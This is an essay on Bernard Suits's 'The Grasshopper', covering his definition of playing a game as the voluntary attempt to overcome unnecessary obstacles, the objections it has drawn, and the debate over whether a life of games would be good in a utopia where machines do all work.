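# Bernard Suits's utopia of games and the question of meaning after AI abundance

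## What does Suits mean by playing a game?

Bernard Suits (1925–2007) was a philosopher at the University of Waterloo in Canada who wrote about games, sport and play. In *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978), the only book he published, he defined what it is to play a game and argued that people in an ideal world would do little else. The book retells Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper as a comic dialogue in the manner of Plato. In the fable, the ant stores food all summer while the grasshopper plays, and in winter the grasshopper starves. Suits keeps the plot but reverses the moral. His Grasshopper knows he will starve, would rather die than work, and defends that choice to two disciples, Skepticus and Prudence. The book now comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence because in Suits's ideal world "wholly automated machines" do everything people ordinarily call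 work.

The Grasshopper's defence starts from prudence, the willingness to give up something good, such as leisure, when nothing else will secure something better, such as survival. A prudent person also wants to make as few of these sacrifices as possible, ideally none. Prudence therefore aims, like preventive medicine, at a world where it is no longer needed. Skepticus objects that nobody wants to be wholly ant or wholly grasshopper, and that labour is valuable because it lets people play. The Grasshopper replies that the only case against his way of life rests on "the contingent fact that at present one dies if one does not work", a passage reprinted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026). He adds that he would cease to exist either way, because he would die in winter if he didn't work in summer, and would no longer be the Grasshopper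 if he did. This dilemma should not persuade a human being, who can take a job without ceasing to exist. The remark about contingency matters more, because it implies that people might someday be able to survive without working.

The fable rests on a division of human activity into work and play. Work, for Suits, is instrumental activity, "doing things we value for the sake of something else". Play is autotelic activity, valued for its own sake. Where playing games fits in this division is less obvious than it looks, and Suits had spent more than a decade on the question before the book appeared. *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) traces the book's two halves to two papers from 1967. Suits's vision of utopia grew out of "Is Life a Game We Are Playing?", which suggested that life may be a game whose players do not know they are playing, and drew the slogan "Life is a game. Live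 accordingly." His definition of playing a game grew out of "What Is a Game?"

### Building the definition

Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, starts from the common view that playing games differs from working. A rational worker looks for the most efficient means to a goal, while a golfer seems to do the reverse. Anyone who merely wanted a small ball in a hole would put it there by hand, not walk several hundred yards away and hit it with a stick. This suggests that a game is the pursuit of a goal by deliberately inefficient means, but Suits finds a difficulty with that definition. The golfer's aim is to sink the ball in as few strokes as possible, and a stroke is a swing of a club. A club is therefore not an inefficient means to that aim, because nothing else would count.

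He avoids this problem by separating two goals that the word "winning" can refer to. One is a state of affairs that someone can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. In the book he calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game. The other is the lusory goal, winning, which a player can reach only by following the rules. Carrying the ball to the hole by hand is an efficient way to reach the prelusory goal, but it can't achieve the lusory goal because it breaks the rules. Games are inefficient only as ways of reaching the prelusory goal.

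Suits's full definition has four parts. To play a game is to try to bring about a specific state of affairs (the prelusory goal) using only the means the rules allow (the lusory means). The rules must "prohibit use of more efficient in favour of less efficient means" (which makes them constitutive rules), and the player must accept them "just because they make possible such activity" (the lusory attitude). In a version Suits calls more portable, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

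In golf, the prelusory goal is for the ball to be in the hole. The lusory means are strokes with a club from wherever the ball lies. The constitutive rules forbid easier ways, such as carrying the ball down the fairway or nudging it onto better ground. The lusory attitude is the golfer's willingness to accept these limits because without them there would be no golf to play.

Removing each part shows why it is needed. Without a prelusory goal there is only a performance. Suits denies that Ring around the Rosie is a game because the children go through steps set beforehand, as in a ceremony, and are not trying to bring anything about. He illustrates the need for rules with a story in *The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from the book. Ivan and Abdul, two retired generals with nothing to do, take up sport and break every rule they can get away with. In their last chess match, Ivan moves his queen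 illegally, Abdul puts the queen in his pocket, Ivan glues Abdul's king to the board, and Abdul produces a bottle of solvent. The match ends in a brawl. Once neither man will accept any limit on how the pieces move, no position on the board can settle who has won.

The lusory attitude is the least visible part of Suits's definition. Thomas Hurka isolates it in his half of *Games and the Good*, an exchange with Tasioulas about why games are worth playing. He imagines a farmer who would like a mechanical harvester but cannot afford one, so he harvests by hand. The farmer uses inefficient means to reach his goal, but he is not playing a game because he regrets the inefficiency. Suits makes the same point with two travellers in a dialogue that Broadview Press reprints in *Philosophizing About Games*. Smith wants to get from A to C for a concert, and he starts a petition when he learns that a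 rule forbids the quickest route, through B. Jones, who is under the same rule, will not sign because he is racing a third man, Robinson, to reach C without passing through B. Jones concludes that whoever stopped Smith must have thought Smith was in the race.

On Suits's account, nobody can win a game by cheating. A poker player who hits an opponent on the head and takes the money has more money, but has not won at poker. In the classification that Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, cheats recognise the goal of a game but not its rules, triflers recognise the rules but not the goal, and spoilsports recognise neither. Critics have objected that footballers and basketball players foul on purpose and are plainly still playing. Suits answers that a rule attaching a fixed penalty to a foul extends the constitutive rules, so the foul and its penalty are both part of the game.

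### Playing a game without playing

Hurka's "pure professional" golfer doesn't care about golf and plays only to make money. He does not cheat, because he earns the money by playing golf, and playing golf means keeping its rules. He is playing a game, because he accepts the rules in order to play, which is all the lusory attitude requires. But he does not value the activity for its own sake, so in Suits's terms he is working. Ridge (2021), in *Games and the Good Life*, points out that the "just because" in the definition has to allow for such people, so making the activity possible must be one of the player's reasons for accepting the rules but need not be the only one. Play can also occur without a game, as when a child frolics on a hill.

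In a separate essay, "Words on Play", Suits gave a narrower account of play. He thought that Aristotle, when contemplating the Unmoved Mover, was doing something for its own sake but too serious to be play. He proposed instead that people play when they temporarily divert resources from their normal instrumental purposes to activities they do for their own sake. Ridge points out two awkward results. A soldier who ought to be defending his city but stops for religious contemplation would count as playing, and in a world without instrumental needs nobody could play, because there would be nothing to divert. The simpler sense of play is therefore the one to use for Suits's utopia. Hurka notes that its inhabitants would all be amateurs, since they would have no need of pay, so Suits ends up praising game-playing that is also play.

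A player may not have to be willing. In the television series *Squid Game*, people deep in debt play children's games on a remote island, and guards shoot the losers. Reiland argues in *Squid games and the lusory attitude* that these people really are playing Red Light, Green Light, although they accept its rules on pain of death. Reiland revises Suits's account so that someone must put the rules in force because they make the game possible, but that person need not be the player. In a closed-book exam, for example, the teacher imposes the rules (Suits once told Hurka that sitting an exam is a game). If Reiland is right, playing a game is usually voluntary but doesn't have to be. This change matters little to Suits's larger argument, which concerns people whom nobody forces to do anything.

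### The answer to Wittgenstein

Suits was arguing against Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used games in the *Philosophical Investigations* as his prime example of things that share a name but no single feature. Wittgenstein thought chess, patience, tennis and ring-a-ring-a-roses resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. He advised readers to look and see whether games have something in common, rather than assume they must. Suits agreed with this advice but complained that Wittgenstein had not followed it, and that he "saw very little" because he had decided in advance that games are indefinable.

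Games are hard to define partly because they can look like other activities. Yorke cites an example from the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum, in which a person playing solitaire and a person telling fortunes lay out cards in much the same way, but nobody calls fortune-telling a game. The two people differ in what they are trying to do and why they follow a procedure, and Suits built his definition from those aims and reasons.

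This probably does not refute Wittgenstein. *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position* argues that Wittgenstein opposed only the demand that every definition state an essence, and that Suits failed to find a feature common to all games anyway. Eichberg, in *Do we need a definition of games?*, adds that Wittgenstein's German word, *Spiel*, does not separate play from games as English does. Suits also excludes ring-a-ring-a-roses, which was on Wittgenstein's list of games. Hurka replies that a slight mismatch with the English word "game" would not matter, provided the analysis picks out something unified, close to what people mean, and philosophically interesting. That seems fair, but it concedes that the everyday word may well be as untidy as Wittgenstein said. Suits has still found a single kind of activity that a great many games exemplify, which is all his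 argument about utopia needs.

### Does it let in too much?

Frank McBride objected in 1979 that mountaineering fits Suits's definition, although few people would call it a game. Suits readily counted it as one. A climber who wants to stand on a summit will still turn down a helicopter, and so accepts an unnecessary obstacle even if no rulebook mentions it.

John Tasioulas, replying to Hurka, found cases that are harder to accept as games. As Ridge reports them, a criminal justice system aims to prevent crime, and its officials accept rules against punishing the innocent, or punishing the guilty too harshly, which make that aim harder to reach. Tasioulas says they accept these rules so that they can engage in justified punishment. A state that repels an invader while obeying humanitarian law is in a similar position. Both would literally count as playing games under Suits's definition, which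 Tasioulas thinks absurd. Yorke suspects that Suits may have to accept this conclusion.

Suits had already given a better answer in his 1967 paper. He imagines a bystander who could save a sleeping Professor Snooze by shooting the murderer, Professor Threat, but who believes killing is wrong, tries to wrest the weapon away instead, and arrives too late. The bystander is not playing a game, although a rule has ruled out the most efficient means. He would be playing one if he had no objection to killing and gave up the pistol merely to make his goal "saving Snooze without killing Threat". Moral rules have a reason apart from the activity they shape. A judge spares the innocent because punishing them is wrong, not to make the activity of justified punishment possible. Reiland gives a related reply to Hurka's example of a driver who keeps to the speed limit, arguing that the traffic authority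 imposes the limit for safety, not to make a new activity possible. These replies depend on people's motives, so a judge who cared only about the intricacies of procedure might be playing a game, which is perhaps the right conclusion.

Scott Kretchmar's complaint is more general. If anyone who pursues a goal under artificial constraints may be playing a game, then people may have turned much of their working lives into games without noticing. (He also complained that Suits was too narrow, excluding performances and ignoring games of chance.) Suits would not have seen the first point as an objection. In a 1970 paper he invented a businessman, J. B. Lovegold, who realises that he has been keeping a weak competitor, N. Croach, in business at some cost to his own profits because he enjoys the competition. Lovegold has been playing a game for over a year without knowing it. The Grasshopper goes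 much further and considers the possibility that carpenters, politicians, lovers and saints are all secretly players. The definition does not support so broad a claim, because a carpenter who reaches for the quickest tool is not accepting an artificial constraint and so is not playing a game.

The definition does support the claim that carpentry *could* be a game. Suits puts almost no restriction on the prelusory goal, which may be a finished house or the solution to a scientific problem as easily as a ball in a hole. Whether pursuing the goal counts as a game depends on whether the person has chosen the obstacles. If Hurka's farmer got the harvester he wanted but left it in the barn because he wanted to cut by hand, he would have started to play a game. Suits relies on this breadth when he later argues that games would survive the end of work, because it lets the skilled and absorbing parts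 of present-day work survive as well. It also makes his conclusion less startling, since a life of games need not be a life of golf and chess.

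## Why does Suits think only games would be left in utopia?

In the last chapter of *The Grasshopper*, the hero comes back to life and describes the world in which his way of living would make sense. Suits stipulates that machines in this world do everything that people now call work, and that they are controlled by thought, so nobody has to press a button. Goods are so plentiful that even the greediest person can have yachts, diamonds and mansions as easily as fruit from a tree. Since nobody has to compete for goods, nobody needs a government to make laws or settle disputes about them.

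The inhabitants have no personal troubles either. Suits imagines a new kind of psychotherapy or drug that cures every psychic disturbance. Yorke points out that this cure would have to come before the machines. Otherwise a child who shouted "I wish you were dead" at a parent would kill the parent. Suits blames the present shortage of willing sexual partners on people's inhibitions, so he expects the cure to end the shortage too. This step is weak, because two people in perfect mental health may still not want each other. The utopians also know everything, and no evil can befall them.

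Together these stipulations describe a post-instrumental condition, in which nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose. Suits does not explain how to reach it. He compared his utopia to Cockaygne, the legendary land where cooked geese fly into people's mouths, and remarked that "all Cockaygne lacks is the silicon chip". He wants to find out what people would still have reason to do if they didn't need to work.

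### The argument in steps

Suits develops the argument through conversation and never sets it out formally, but it goes roughly as follows.

1. The ideal of existence is a life in which people do only what they value for its own sake.
2. In Suits's utopia nobody has to do anything for the sake of something else, so people there could live such a life.
3. A life is worth living only if it contains some effort towards a goal.
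4. Labour, government, morality, art, inquiry, love and friendship involve effort only because people lack something, such as goods, knowledge or a good character.
5. Utopians lack nothing, so these activities either vanish or lose the effort that made them worthwhile.
6. Games involve effort because players set obstacles for themselves, and players can value that effort for its own sake.
7. No other activity combines effort and value in this way.
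8. Playing games is therefore the only occupation left in utopia, and the ideal of existence consists in it.

To support the claim that people need effort, Suits observes that a scientist who solves a major problem often feels let down and can't wait to start on another. He calls this the Alexandrian condition, after Alexander the Great, who ran out of worlds to conquer. Games offer a remedy because players can always begin again. Alexander could have given back everything he had won and started over, as chess players divide up the pieces for another game.

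Needing something to strive for seems to conflict with never doing anything for the sake of something else. Suits thinks games resolve this conflict because in a game "what is instrumental is inseparably combined with what is intrinsically valuable". A golfer swings the club to sink the ball, so the swing is a means to an end. But she wants the ball in the hole only as part of playing golf, and the game as a whole serves no further purpose.

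### What disappears

Labour and government disappear as soon as the machines arrive. Morality disappears because Suits thinks it matters only while people fall short of the ideal, just as revolution has no place in the society revolutionaries hope to create. If no wrong can befall anyone, nobody needs rescue or protection. Yorke replies that people conditioned by society to be good could still show virtue. If a child fell into a river, they would have to work out who should jump in and who should stay on the bank. But Suits stipulates a utopia in which no child would be in danger. A better reply may be that people can be kind or honest even when nothing is wrong.

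Suits argues that utopia would have no art because art depicts "the actions and passions of men", in a passage quoted in *Sports in Utopia*, Ploughshares' review of the book. He thinks people without frustrations, fears or moral dilemmas would give artists nothing to depict. This may be true of tragedy, but it is hard to apply to a fugue or a patterned carpet. Utopians could also enjoy old tragedies, just as people who have never lived under a king enjoy plays about kings. Archer and Wildman (2019) also object, in *Playing with Art in Suits’ Utopia*, that even utopians who did nothing but play games would have no reason to avoid the games that involve engaging with artworks.

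Inquiry disappears because there is nothing left to find out. Suits argues that love and friendship could exist only in "extremely attenuated forms". He says that working at a marriage means tolerating each other's shortcomings and helping with them, and utopians have no shortcomings. This is the least convincing of his eliminations. He calls marriage an "intrinsically valued relationship", and on his own account people work for the sake of something else. If the work is no longer necessary, its purpose should remain, so a couple who no longer have to put up with each other's failings can still enjoy each other's company.

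### Striver and Seeker

Suits then imagines two utopians who want something to do. One of them, John Striver, wants to work once travelling and lying on beaches have lost their appeal, so he takes up carpentry. He could have a house at once by thinking of one, but he builds it by hand. Ploughshares compares such a carpenter to a basketball player who dribbles down the court, though a team that only wanted the ball in the basket could use a ladder.

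Striver's carpentry now fits Suits's definition of a game. The prelusory goal is a finished house, and the lusory means are tools and his own labour. The constitutive rule forbids him to order the house from the machines. He has the lusory attitude because he accepts this rule in order to have carpentry to do. Before the machines existed, the same carpentry would have been work.

William Seeker wants to make discoveries, although the machines already hold every answer. He can still do science if he refuses to look the answers up, as someone doing a crossword ignores the printed solution. His prelusory goal is to know the answer, and his rule excludes the quickest way to reach it. Suits treats mending a kitchen sink and doing philosophy the same way, although it is hard to say when a game of philosophy is finished.

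Games bring back much of what Suits removed. Players can admire one another and share their successes, so love and friendship are possible again. The joy of victory and the bitterness of defeat give artists some emotions to work with, and morality may survive as sportsmanship. Suits's conclusion is therefore less bleak than it first seems. It is also less surprising, because in a world with no necessary obstacles, any obstacle a person chooses to overcome is an unnecessary one. Building houses, running experiments and arguing all become games, even if people do them exactly as before.

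### Can there be games without scarcity?

Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, argue that Suits's definitions make it impossible to play games in his utopia. Their argument starts with Smith, a character who chooses to take the long way home. Smith wants to get home, follows a rule against the shorter route, and accepts the rule just to have the longer walk. Skepticus thinks Smith is a counterexample to the definition of playing a game, because he seems to meet every condition but is only out for a walk.

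The Grasshopper replies that efficiency means reaching a goal while using as little as possible of a limited resource, so using more of an unlimited resource is not inefficient. If Smith has no other use for his time, the long route uses up nothing limited, and he is not playing a game. If he has another goal that also takes time, he may be playing a game, which Suits calls a "race with the sun".

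This reply protects the definition but causes a problem for utopia. Erspamer and Ridge set out the problem as a short proof. Playing a game requires a rule that imposes inefficiency, and inefficiency requires a scarce resource. Suits's utopia has no scarcity of any kind, so nobody there can play a game. They say nobody had noticed this contradiction for 43 years, although Yorke had remarked in a footnote that Suits's account of efficiency bears directly on his world of superabundance.

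Suits gives a possible answer in *Return of the Grasshopper*, a sequel he completed but Routledge didn't publish in full until 2023, sixteen years after his death. He describes games there as machines for producing scarcity. The world has plenty of playing cards, but a card game limits its players to fifty-two. Games can therefore create new kinds of scarcity without making anyone poorer, and perhaps inefficiency requires no other scarcity.

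Erspamer and Ridge reply that a means can be inefficient only relative to a goal, so it matters which goal Suits has in mind. If it is the prelusory goal, such as a ball being in a hole, then utopians have unlimited resources for reaching it. A computer could move the ball there instantly in response to a thought. The rules of golf would still forbid this, but by Suits's definition they would impose no inefficiency, because nothing the golfer uses up is scarce.

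If the goal is the lusory one, winning, then the rules create scarcity but still don't make anything inefficient. A poker player has a limited number of aces and would have a stronger hand with more. But taking extra aces from another pack is not a more efficient way to win at poker, because a player who does so hasn't won. Rules create inefficiency only when they exclude a better way to reach the goal, and the only way to reach the lusory goal is to follow the rules. Suits had relied on the same fact when he separated the two goals.

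Time might still be scarce in utopia. If utopians die, the months Striver spends building a house by hand are months he can't spend on anything else, so his method is inefficient even in Suits's strict sense. But Yorke notes that mortal utopians would still have a longer life to work for. Suits can either keep time scarce and accept that some instrumental activity would remain, or make the utopians immortal and face the contradiction again.

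A better solution, which Erspamer and Ridge favour, is Hurka's proposal to replace inefficiency with difficulty in the definition. On this view, players accept the rules to make possible an activity they value for the difficulty those rules create. A long-distance hole-in-one is difficult however many golf balls and supercomputers there are. The proposal also explains why Smith is not playing a game if he takes the long way for a change of scenery, but may be if he takes it for the challenge. Professionals who care only about money still count as players, provided enough other people accept the rules for the sake of the challenge.

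Hurka's version also has drawbacks. Roulette takes no skill, so he has to call it difficult in the sense that the player will probably lose. Some children's games are not difficult in either sense, and he may have to deny that they are games. These drawbacks seem tolerable, especially since Hurka is trying to improve the concept and not just describe how people use the word.

The repair makes it harder to argue that *only* games would be left. Under Suits's definition, Striver is playing a game as soon as he turns down the machine-made house so that he has some building to do, but under Hurka's he must value the difficulty. If he built only because he liked the smell of timber and the rhythm of hammering, he would be doing something for its own sake that wasn't a game.

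### Is anything else left?

Making music raises a similar problem, even under Suits's own definition. If a pianist only wants to hear a sonata, a machine could produce it, so playing it by hand might be a game. But if she wants to play the sonata herself, no machine can do that for her, so she isn't giving up a more efficient means, and she may not be trying to overcome anything. Suits excludes performances from games in any case. Her playing is therefore an autotelic activity that would remain after work ends but would not be a game.

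Contemplation survives too, since nothing in utopia would stop Aristotle from contemplating the Unmoved Mover. Yorke suggests that utopians might cultivate a peaceful contentment, which Suits called nirvana, and that competitive games might even get in its way. Utopians could also enjoy simpler pleasures, such as swimming in a warm sea or gossiping with friends. Suits can object that a life of only these would be dull. That may be right, but it shows only that a good life needs *some* effort. To reach his conclusion, Suits needs the stronger claim that every worthwhile activity in a good life has to involve effort.

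Instrumental activity also probably would not disappear altogether. Yorke cites Andrew Holowchak's objection that a utopian who orders dinner by telepathy is still doing something in order to eat. Yorke adds that relieving boredom is a need as well. If utopians play games in order not to be bored, their games are a means to something else, which Suits wanted to avoid. Suits could answer that people often take something up out of boredom and come to love it for itself. This seems true, but utopia would then have very little instrumental activity instead of none.

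### How the vision ends

Suits follows his argument with a vision that seems to undo it. The Grasshopper sees the utopians come to feel that "if their lives were merely games, then those lives were scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves, and then others, that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, and eventually they ban the computers. In time, everybody believes that carpentry and science are vital tasks, and games go back to being pastimes. These people are still playing games but no longer know it. If they learned the truth, the Grasshopper says, they would feel that their lives had been "a mere stage play or empty dream", and they would vanish on the spot. The book opens with a similar recurring dream, in which the Grasshopper persuades people that they are playing games and each of them ceases to exist.

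The Grasshopper accepts that most people won't find life worth living unless they can believe they are doing something useful. If so, a life of games is not ideal for most people as they are now. A defender of Suits could blame the people, who have brought the values of scarcity into a world of plenty. But Suits stipulated that utopians know everything and have no psychic disturbance. Such people should not be able to fool themselves about the value of a house, or despair on learning something they already knew. The people in the vision therefore don't seem to be full utopians.

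A Research Outreach profile of the scholar Deborah Vossen describes the ending as a choice between "oblivion" and "delusion". Vossen hopes to escape this choice by designing games with goals that matter. Suits makes his own attempt in *Return of the Grasshopper*. Sailors's *Grasshoppers in the House* reports that Suits describes the games of people who love their work as "occupational methadone", which weans them off a life of labour and onto a life of play. At the end of the sequel, the ants beg the grasshoppers for something to do, and the grasshoppers invite them in. Those who learn to live by playing games are happy, while those who can't learn remain outside and die. This rescues utopia by restricting it to people who can enjoy it. Elsewhere in the sequel, Suits writes more pessimistically that "Utopia is found only to be thrown away again and again".

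Suits was also inconsistent about whether he was recommending this utopia. In *The Grasshopper* he calls it "the ideal of existence". In a 1984 article, "Games and Utopia: Posthumous Reflections", he denies that it is "ideally desirable" and calls it "simply a state of affairs that is logically inevitable". He reasons that people work so that they won't have to, and that given infinite time they will finish all the work and only games will remain. Yorke thinks Suits contradicts himself needlessly, since a state of affairs could be both inevitable and ideal.

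The claim of inevitability is hard to accept. Humanity may not have infinite time, and finishing one task often creates another. People may also want to keep some of their work, as the people in Suits's closing vision do when they ban the computers. The claim about the ideal does not depend on any of this, because a way of life could be the best possible even if nobody ever lived it. But Suits still needs a reason to think that striving for things one doesn't need is good. The elimination argument can't provide one, because games could be the last occupation left and still not be worth much.

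## Could a life of playing games be a good life?

Thomas Hurka admires Suits's definition but, in his exchange with Tasioulas, rejects Suits's conclusion that playing games is the supreme good. He defends the weaker claim that it is one good among several. In a *New Statesman* article, Hurka (2019) lists pleasure, understanding and love among the others. Even the weaker claim needs an argument, because it isn't obvious why getting a ball into a hole by an awkward route should make anyone's life better.

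### Difficulty and the love of it

Hurka argues that difficult activities are good in themselves. Most people think achievements add something to a life, and difficulty seems to be the main thing that separates an achievement from an ordinary success. Tying a shoelace is not an achievement unless a disability makes it hard, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale.

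Hurka also appeals to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person wants. Someone on the machine may think she is climbing Everest, but she isn't climbing anything. Hurka concludes that a good life needs a connection to reality. This includes knowledge, in which a person's beliefs fit the world, and achievement, in which she makes the world fit her goals. A utopian golfer really gets the ball into the hole, so she has a connection to reality that the person on the machine lacks.

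To show why some achievements are worth more than others, Hurka offers an admittedly artificial way of scoring them. Each goal a person reaches, other than by luck, earns one unit, plus one more for every other goal reached as a means to it. Suppose Suits's carpenter, John Striver, builds a house. He cuts timber and joins frames to put up the walls, and sets rafters and lays tiles to put on the roof. These four basic tasks earn 1 unit each. The walls and the roof earn 3 each, because each has two tasks beneath it, and the house earns 7, because it has six goals beneath it. The total is 7 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 17, whereas seven unconnected goals would earn only 7. If Striver had ordered the house from the machines by thinking of it, he would have scored 1.

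A goal counts only if the person reaches it, so someone who completes all the intermediate steps but misses the top goal through bad luck scores 10 instead of 17. Hurka would give extra credit for precision and for tasks of different kinds, and might give little for one task repeated many times. Golf does well by these standards because it calls for long drives, accurate putts and strategic decisions. The exact numbers don't matter, since the model is meant to explain why complex activities are both harder and better: each extra step is another place to fail and another thing to keep in mind. The model works less well for brute strength, and Hurka admits he can't say why people admire weightlifting but not pie-eating contests.

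The lusory attitude is another source of value. Hurka holds, as Aristotle did, that if something is good, then loving it for what makes it good is also good. If another person's happiness is good, for example, so is being glad of it. Utopians, as amateurs, do something difficult and also love it for its difficulty, while Hurka's pure professional has only the first of these goods. But loving difficulty is good only if difficulty is good, which has to be shown separately.

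Hurka also thinks that an activity's value can lie entirely in the process. Aristotle would have disagreed. He thought that when an activity aims at a product, the product is better than the activity, so an activity with a worthless product must be worthless too. Hurka finds his own view in Karl Marx, who expected people to keep producing things for the sake of producing them after scarcity had ended. Striver builds his house in this spirit, and on Hurka's model it scores 17 whether or not anybody needs it.

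### What push-button medicine leaves out

But it does seem to matter whether anybody needs the result. Hurka imagines two equally difficult activities, one of which frees a nation from oppression while the other wins a chess tournament. He thinks the political struggle is better in itself as well as in its effects. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a person who spends her life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives after her death because of her efforts, her life will have been better. Hurka concludes that when an activity succeeds in producing something good, the activity itself becomes more valuable. Games can't have this extra value because their goals are trivial, which is why Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than Garry Kasparov.

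This creates a problem for Suits's utopia. Its inhabitants could play at medicine by following the same complex procedures doctors use today. But if anyone can cure a disease by pressing a button, the player's efforts lack the value of actually curing people. Hurka credits this point about Suits to an unpublished paper by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. The game would also be hard to play at all. Either someone presses the button first and the player has nobody to treat, or the patients stay ill for the sake of the game, which would be cruel.

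Hurka doesn't think this makes utopia worse than the present world. G. E. Moore observed that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, and nobody would add pain to the world to make room for compassion. Utopia would still have pleasure, knowledge and difficult achievements, and Hurka thinks these could make it better on balance than any world where useful work is possible.

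That seems right about disease, since patients gain more from the button than doctors lose. But the doctors do lose something, and a world can improve while some lives in it become less admirable. Hurka's reply also relies on utopia having goods other than games. He thinks a life of nothing but games would contain real achievement and the love of it, but would lack much else that makes a life good. Kagan is harsher. In a remark that Yorke quotes, he doubts that game-playing is "a rich enough diet" to make life in utopia worth living.

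### Play, beauty and the struggle itself

John Tasioulas disagrees with Hurka and thinks the main good in games is play, not achievement. Factory workers who kick a ball about at lunchtime and a pensioner who enjoys her weekly bingo aren't achieving much, but their games are still good for them. He suspects Hurka of defending games in the spirit of the work ethic.

Tasioulas's main counterexample, which Ridge recounts, is Joe, who counts blades of grass. Joe counts by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day, and tries to cover as many lawns as he can in a year and remember the results. He becomes ten times as good at it as an amateur. He finds it fulfilling but gets little pleasure from it. The counting is difficult, but Tasioulas thinks it is worthless. Tasioulas finds it easier to see Joe's skill as an achievement if Joe enjoys the counting, spends no more than a week a year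 on it, and competes with other people at an annual festival.

Hurka could reply that counting grass is a single task repeated endlessly, which his model already lets him rate lower. That helps, but it doesn't explain why adding enjoyment and company improves the case so much. Tasioulas's view is encouraging for utopians without much talent, since both bingo and chess would do them good. It is less encouraging about a life of nothing but games, because Tasioulas regards play as only one part of human welfare, and Joe's counting looks worst when it takes up his whole life.

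Ridge thinks that play and achievement can each explain the value of the other. Enjoying a chess game may be part of what makes winning it worthwhile. But a win may also be worthwhile because the winner found a beautiful combination, in which case enjoying the win is better than merely having fun. Ridge agrees with Tasioulas that an achievement needs some value besides difficulty to be worthwhile. One man grew his fingernails to a combined length of more than nine metres and ended up in constant pain, unable to open his hand. He showed great perseverance, but Ridge doesn't think the result was worth anything.

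At present, health and fitness can supply the other value that difficulty needs. Utopians would be healthy anyway, so they would have to get that value from things like fun, beauty and humour. Ridge thinks these would survive, which makes games an unusually "resilient" source of value. He finds this hopeful, because it would be depressing if people needed disease and natural disasters to give them something worth doing. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks utopia would be worthless, but it doesn't follow that games would be enough.

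The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks the value of playing a game lies in the struggle. *Competition as Cooperation* describes "striving play", in which people adopt a goal for the experience of pursuing it. A striving basketball player tries hard to win, but only because trying makes the game absorbing, and she stops caring about the score when the game ends. An opponent who blocks her shot gives her the struggle she wants. This matters in utopia because competitive games have losers. On Hurka's model the loser's play is worth less, but two striving players can both get everything they wanted from the game.

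The right attitude isn't enough, however. Nguyen gives the example of a man who persuades his wife to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players lie to and betray one another, even though he suspects she will hate it. She is miserable all evening. Badly matched opponents can also spoil a game. If Nguyen is right, how good a life of games would be depends on the games and the other players.

In a later book, *Games: Agency as Art*, Nguyen adds that games let players experience beauty in their own actions. A climber may feel the grace of a sequence of moves, or a harmony between her abilities and a climb that demands all of them. Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, doubts that this accounts for much of the value of games. A distance runner who forces herself on through exhaustion is doing something hard but not obviously beautiful. A novice on an easy climb can be as fully stretched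 as an expert on a difficult one, so this kind of harmony gives the novice no reason to improve. Nguyen replies in *Defending Games* that achievement alone can't explain the variety of ways people play, and that aesthetic value is at least as important.

Hurka's point about the novice is a fair objection to harmony as a measure of excellence, but in utopia it might be an advantage. Everyone could have this experience whatever their ability, and an expert tired of one game could become a beginner at another.

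Utopian games might lack the pressure that some players enjoy now. Hurka points out that golfers relish pressure, and that most people feel it only when money or a career is at stake. Suits saw part of this problem. Yorke reports that Suits thought utopians could not play poker, because they would have nothing to lose, but could play bridge. Perhaps championships would create some pressure, since there can be only one champion however much the machines produce.

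Gingerich (2018) suggests in *Freedom and the Value of Games* that games give players an experience of freedom, partly because nobody has to play them. Games also let players see their decisions through to a result, whereas someone trying to save Venice may never know whether she has succeeded. Some of this freedom might be lost in utopia, because if people there had to play games to avoid despair, playing would no longer feel optional.

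### Would everybody be bored?

Suits did expect despair. He thought people with nothing left to conquer would fall into the Alexandrian condition, and that without games they would "die—or go mad—from boredom". Yorke points out that a society hardly seems ideal if people would rather die than live in it.

To remove the contradiction, Yorke divides the history of utopia into two phases. In the first, just after the machines take over, people who have organised their lives around work lose it as if everyone had retired on the same day. Some people enjoy retirement, but others find it empty. Yorke places Suits's "occupational methadone", and the deaths of those who can't learn to play, in this phase. Life becomes what Suits calls the ideal of existence only in the second phase, much later, when the survivors have learned to enjoy new games designed for a world of plenty.

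This makes Suits consistent, but his case now depends on whether the new games can hold people's interest, possibly forever, since Yorke notes that the machines might make people immortal. Bernard Williams argued that if an immortal person's character stays the same, her life will eventually become repetitive, and if it changes enough to prevent this, she will in effect have become somebody else. Sophie-Grace Chappell replies that people can be *justifiably* bored with one thing only if there is something else that they are not justifiably bored with. Yorke concludes that individual utopians might tire of particular games but are unlikely all to despair at once.

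Chappell's reply is less comforting than Yorke suggests, because unjustified boredom is just as unpleasant. But Yorke also makes the simpler point that boredom takes many forms and rarely drives people to suicide. People can be bored because they are stuck on a train, because they have had too much of what they wanted, or because they find everything meaningless. What relieves one person's boredom may make another's worse. Suits was probably wrong both to predict a general collapse and to expect games to cure everyone. Boredom is a serious risk in a life of games, but not a reason to think nobody could live one well.

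### Can anyone judge games that don't exist yet?

At the end of *The Grasshopper*, Suits urges people to "begin the immense work of devising these wonderful games now", so that they have something to do if utopia arrives. He wants them to store up games like food for winter, but he doesn't describe any of them. Yorke infers that Suits did not think carpentry and other old jobs would be enough, since otherwise nobody would need new games.

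Yorke tries to work out what utopia's games could be by elimination. No harm or wrongdoing is possible in utopia, so he excludes boxing and games that depend on lying, such as Diplomacy. He also excludes boring games, such as noughts and crosses, which has a known solution, and Snakes and Ladders, which is pure chance. Even chess would be boring, because utopians would have all the knowledge there is and endless time to study the game. Any games that remain must be very different from the ones people know.

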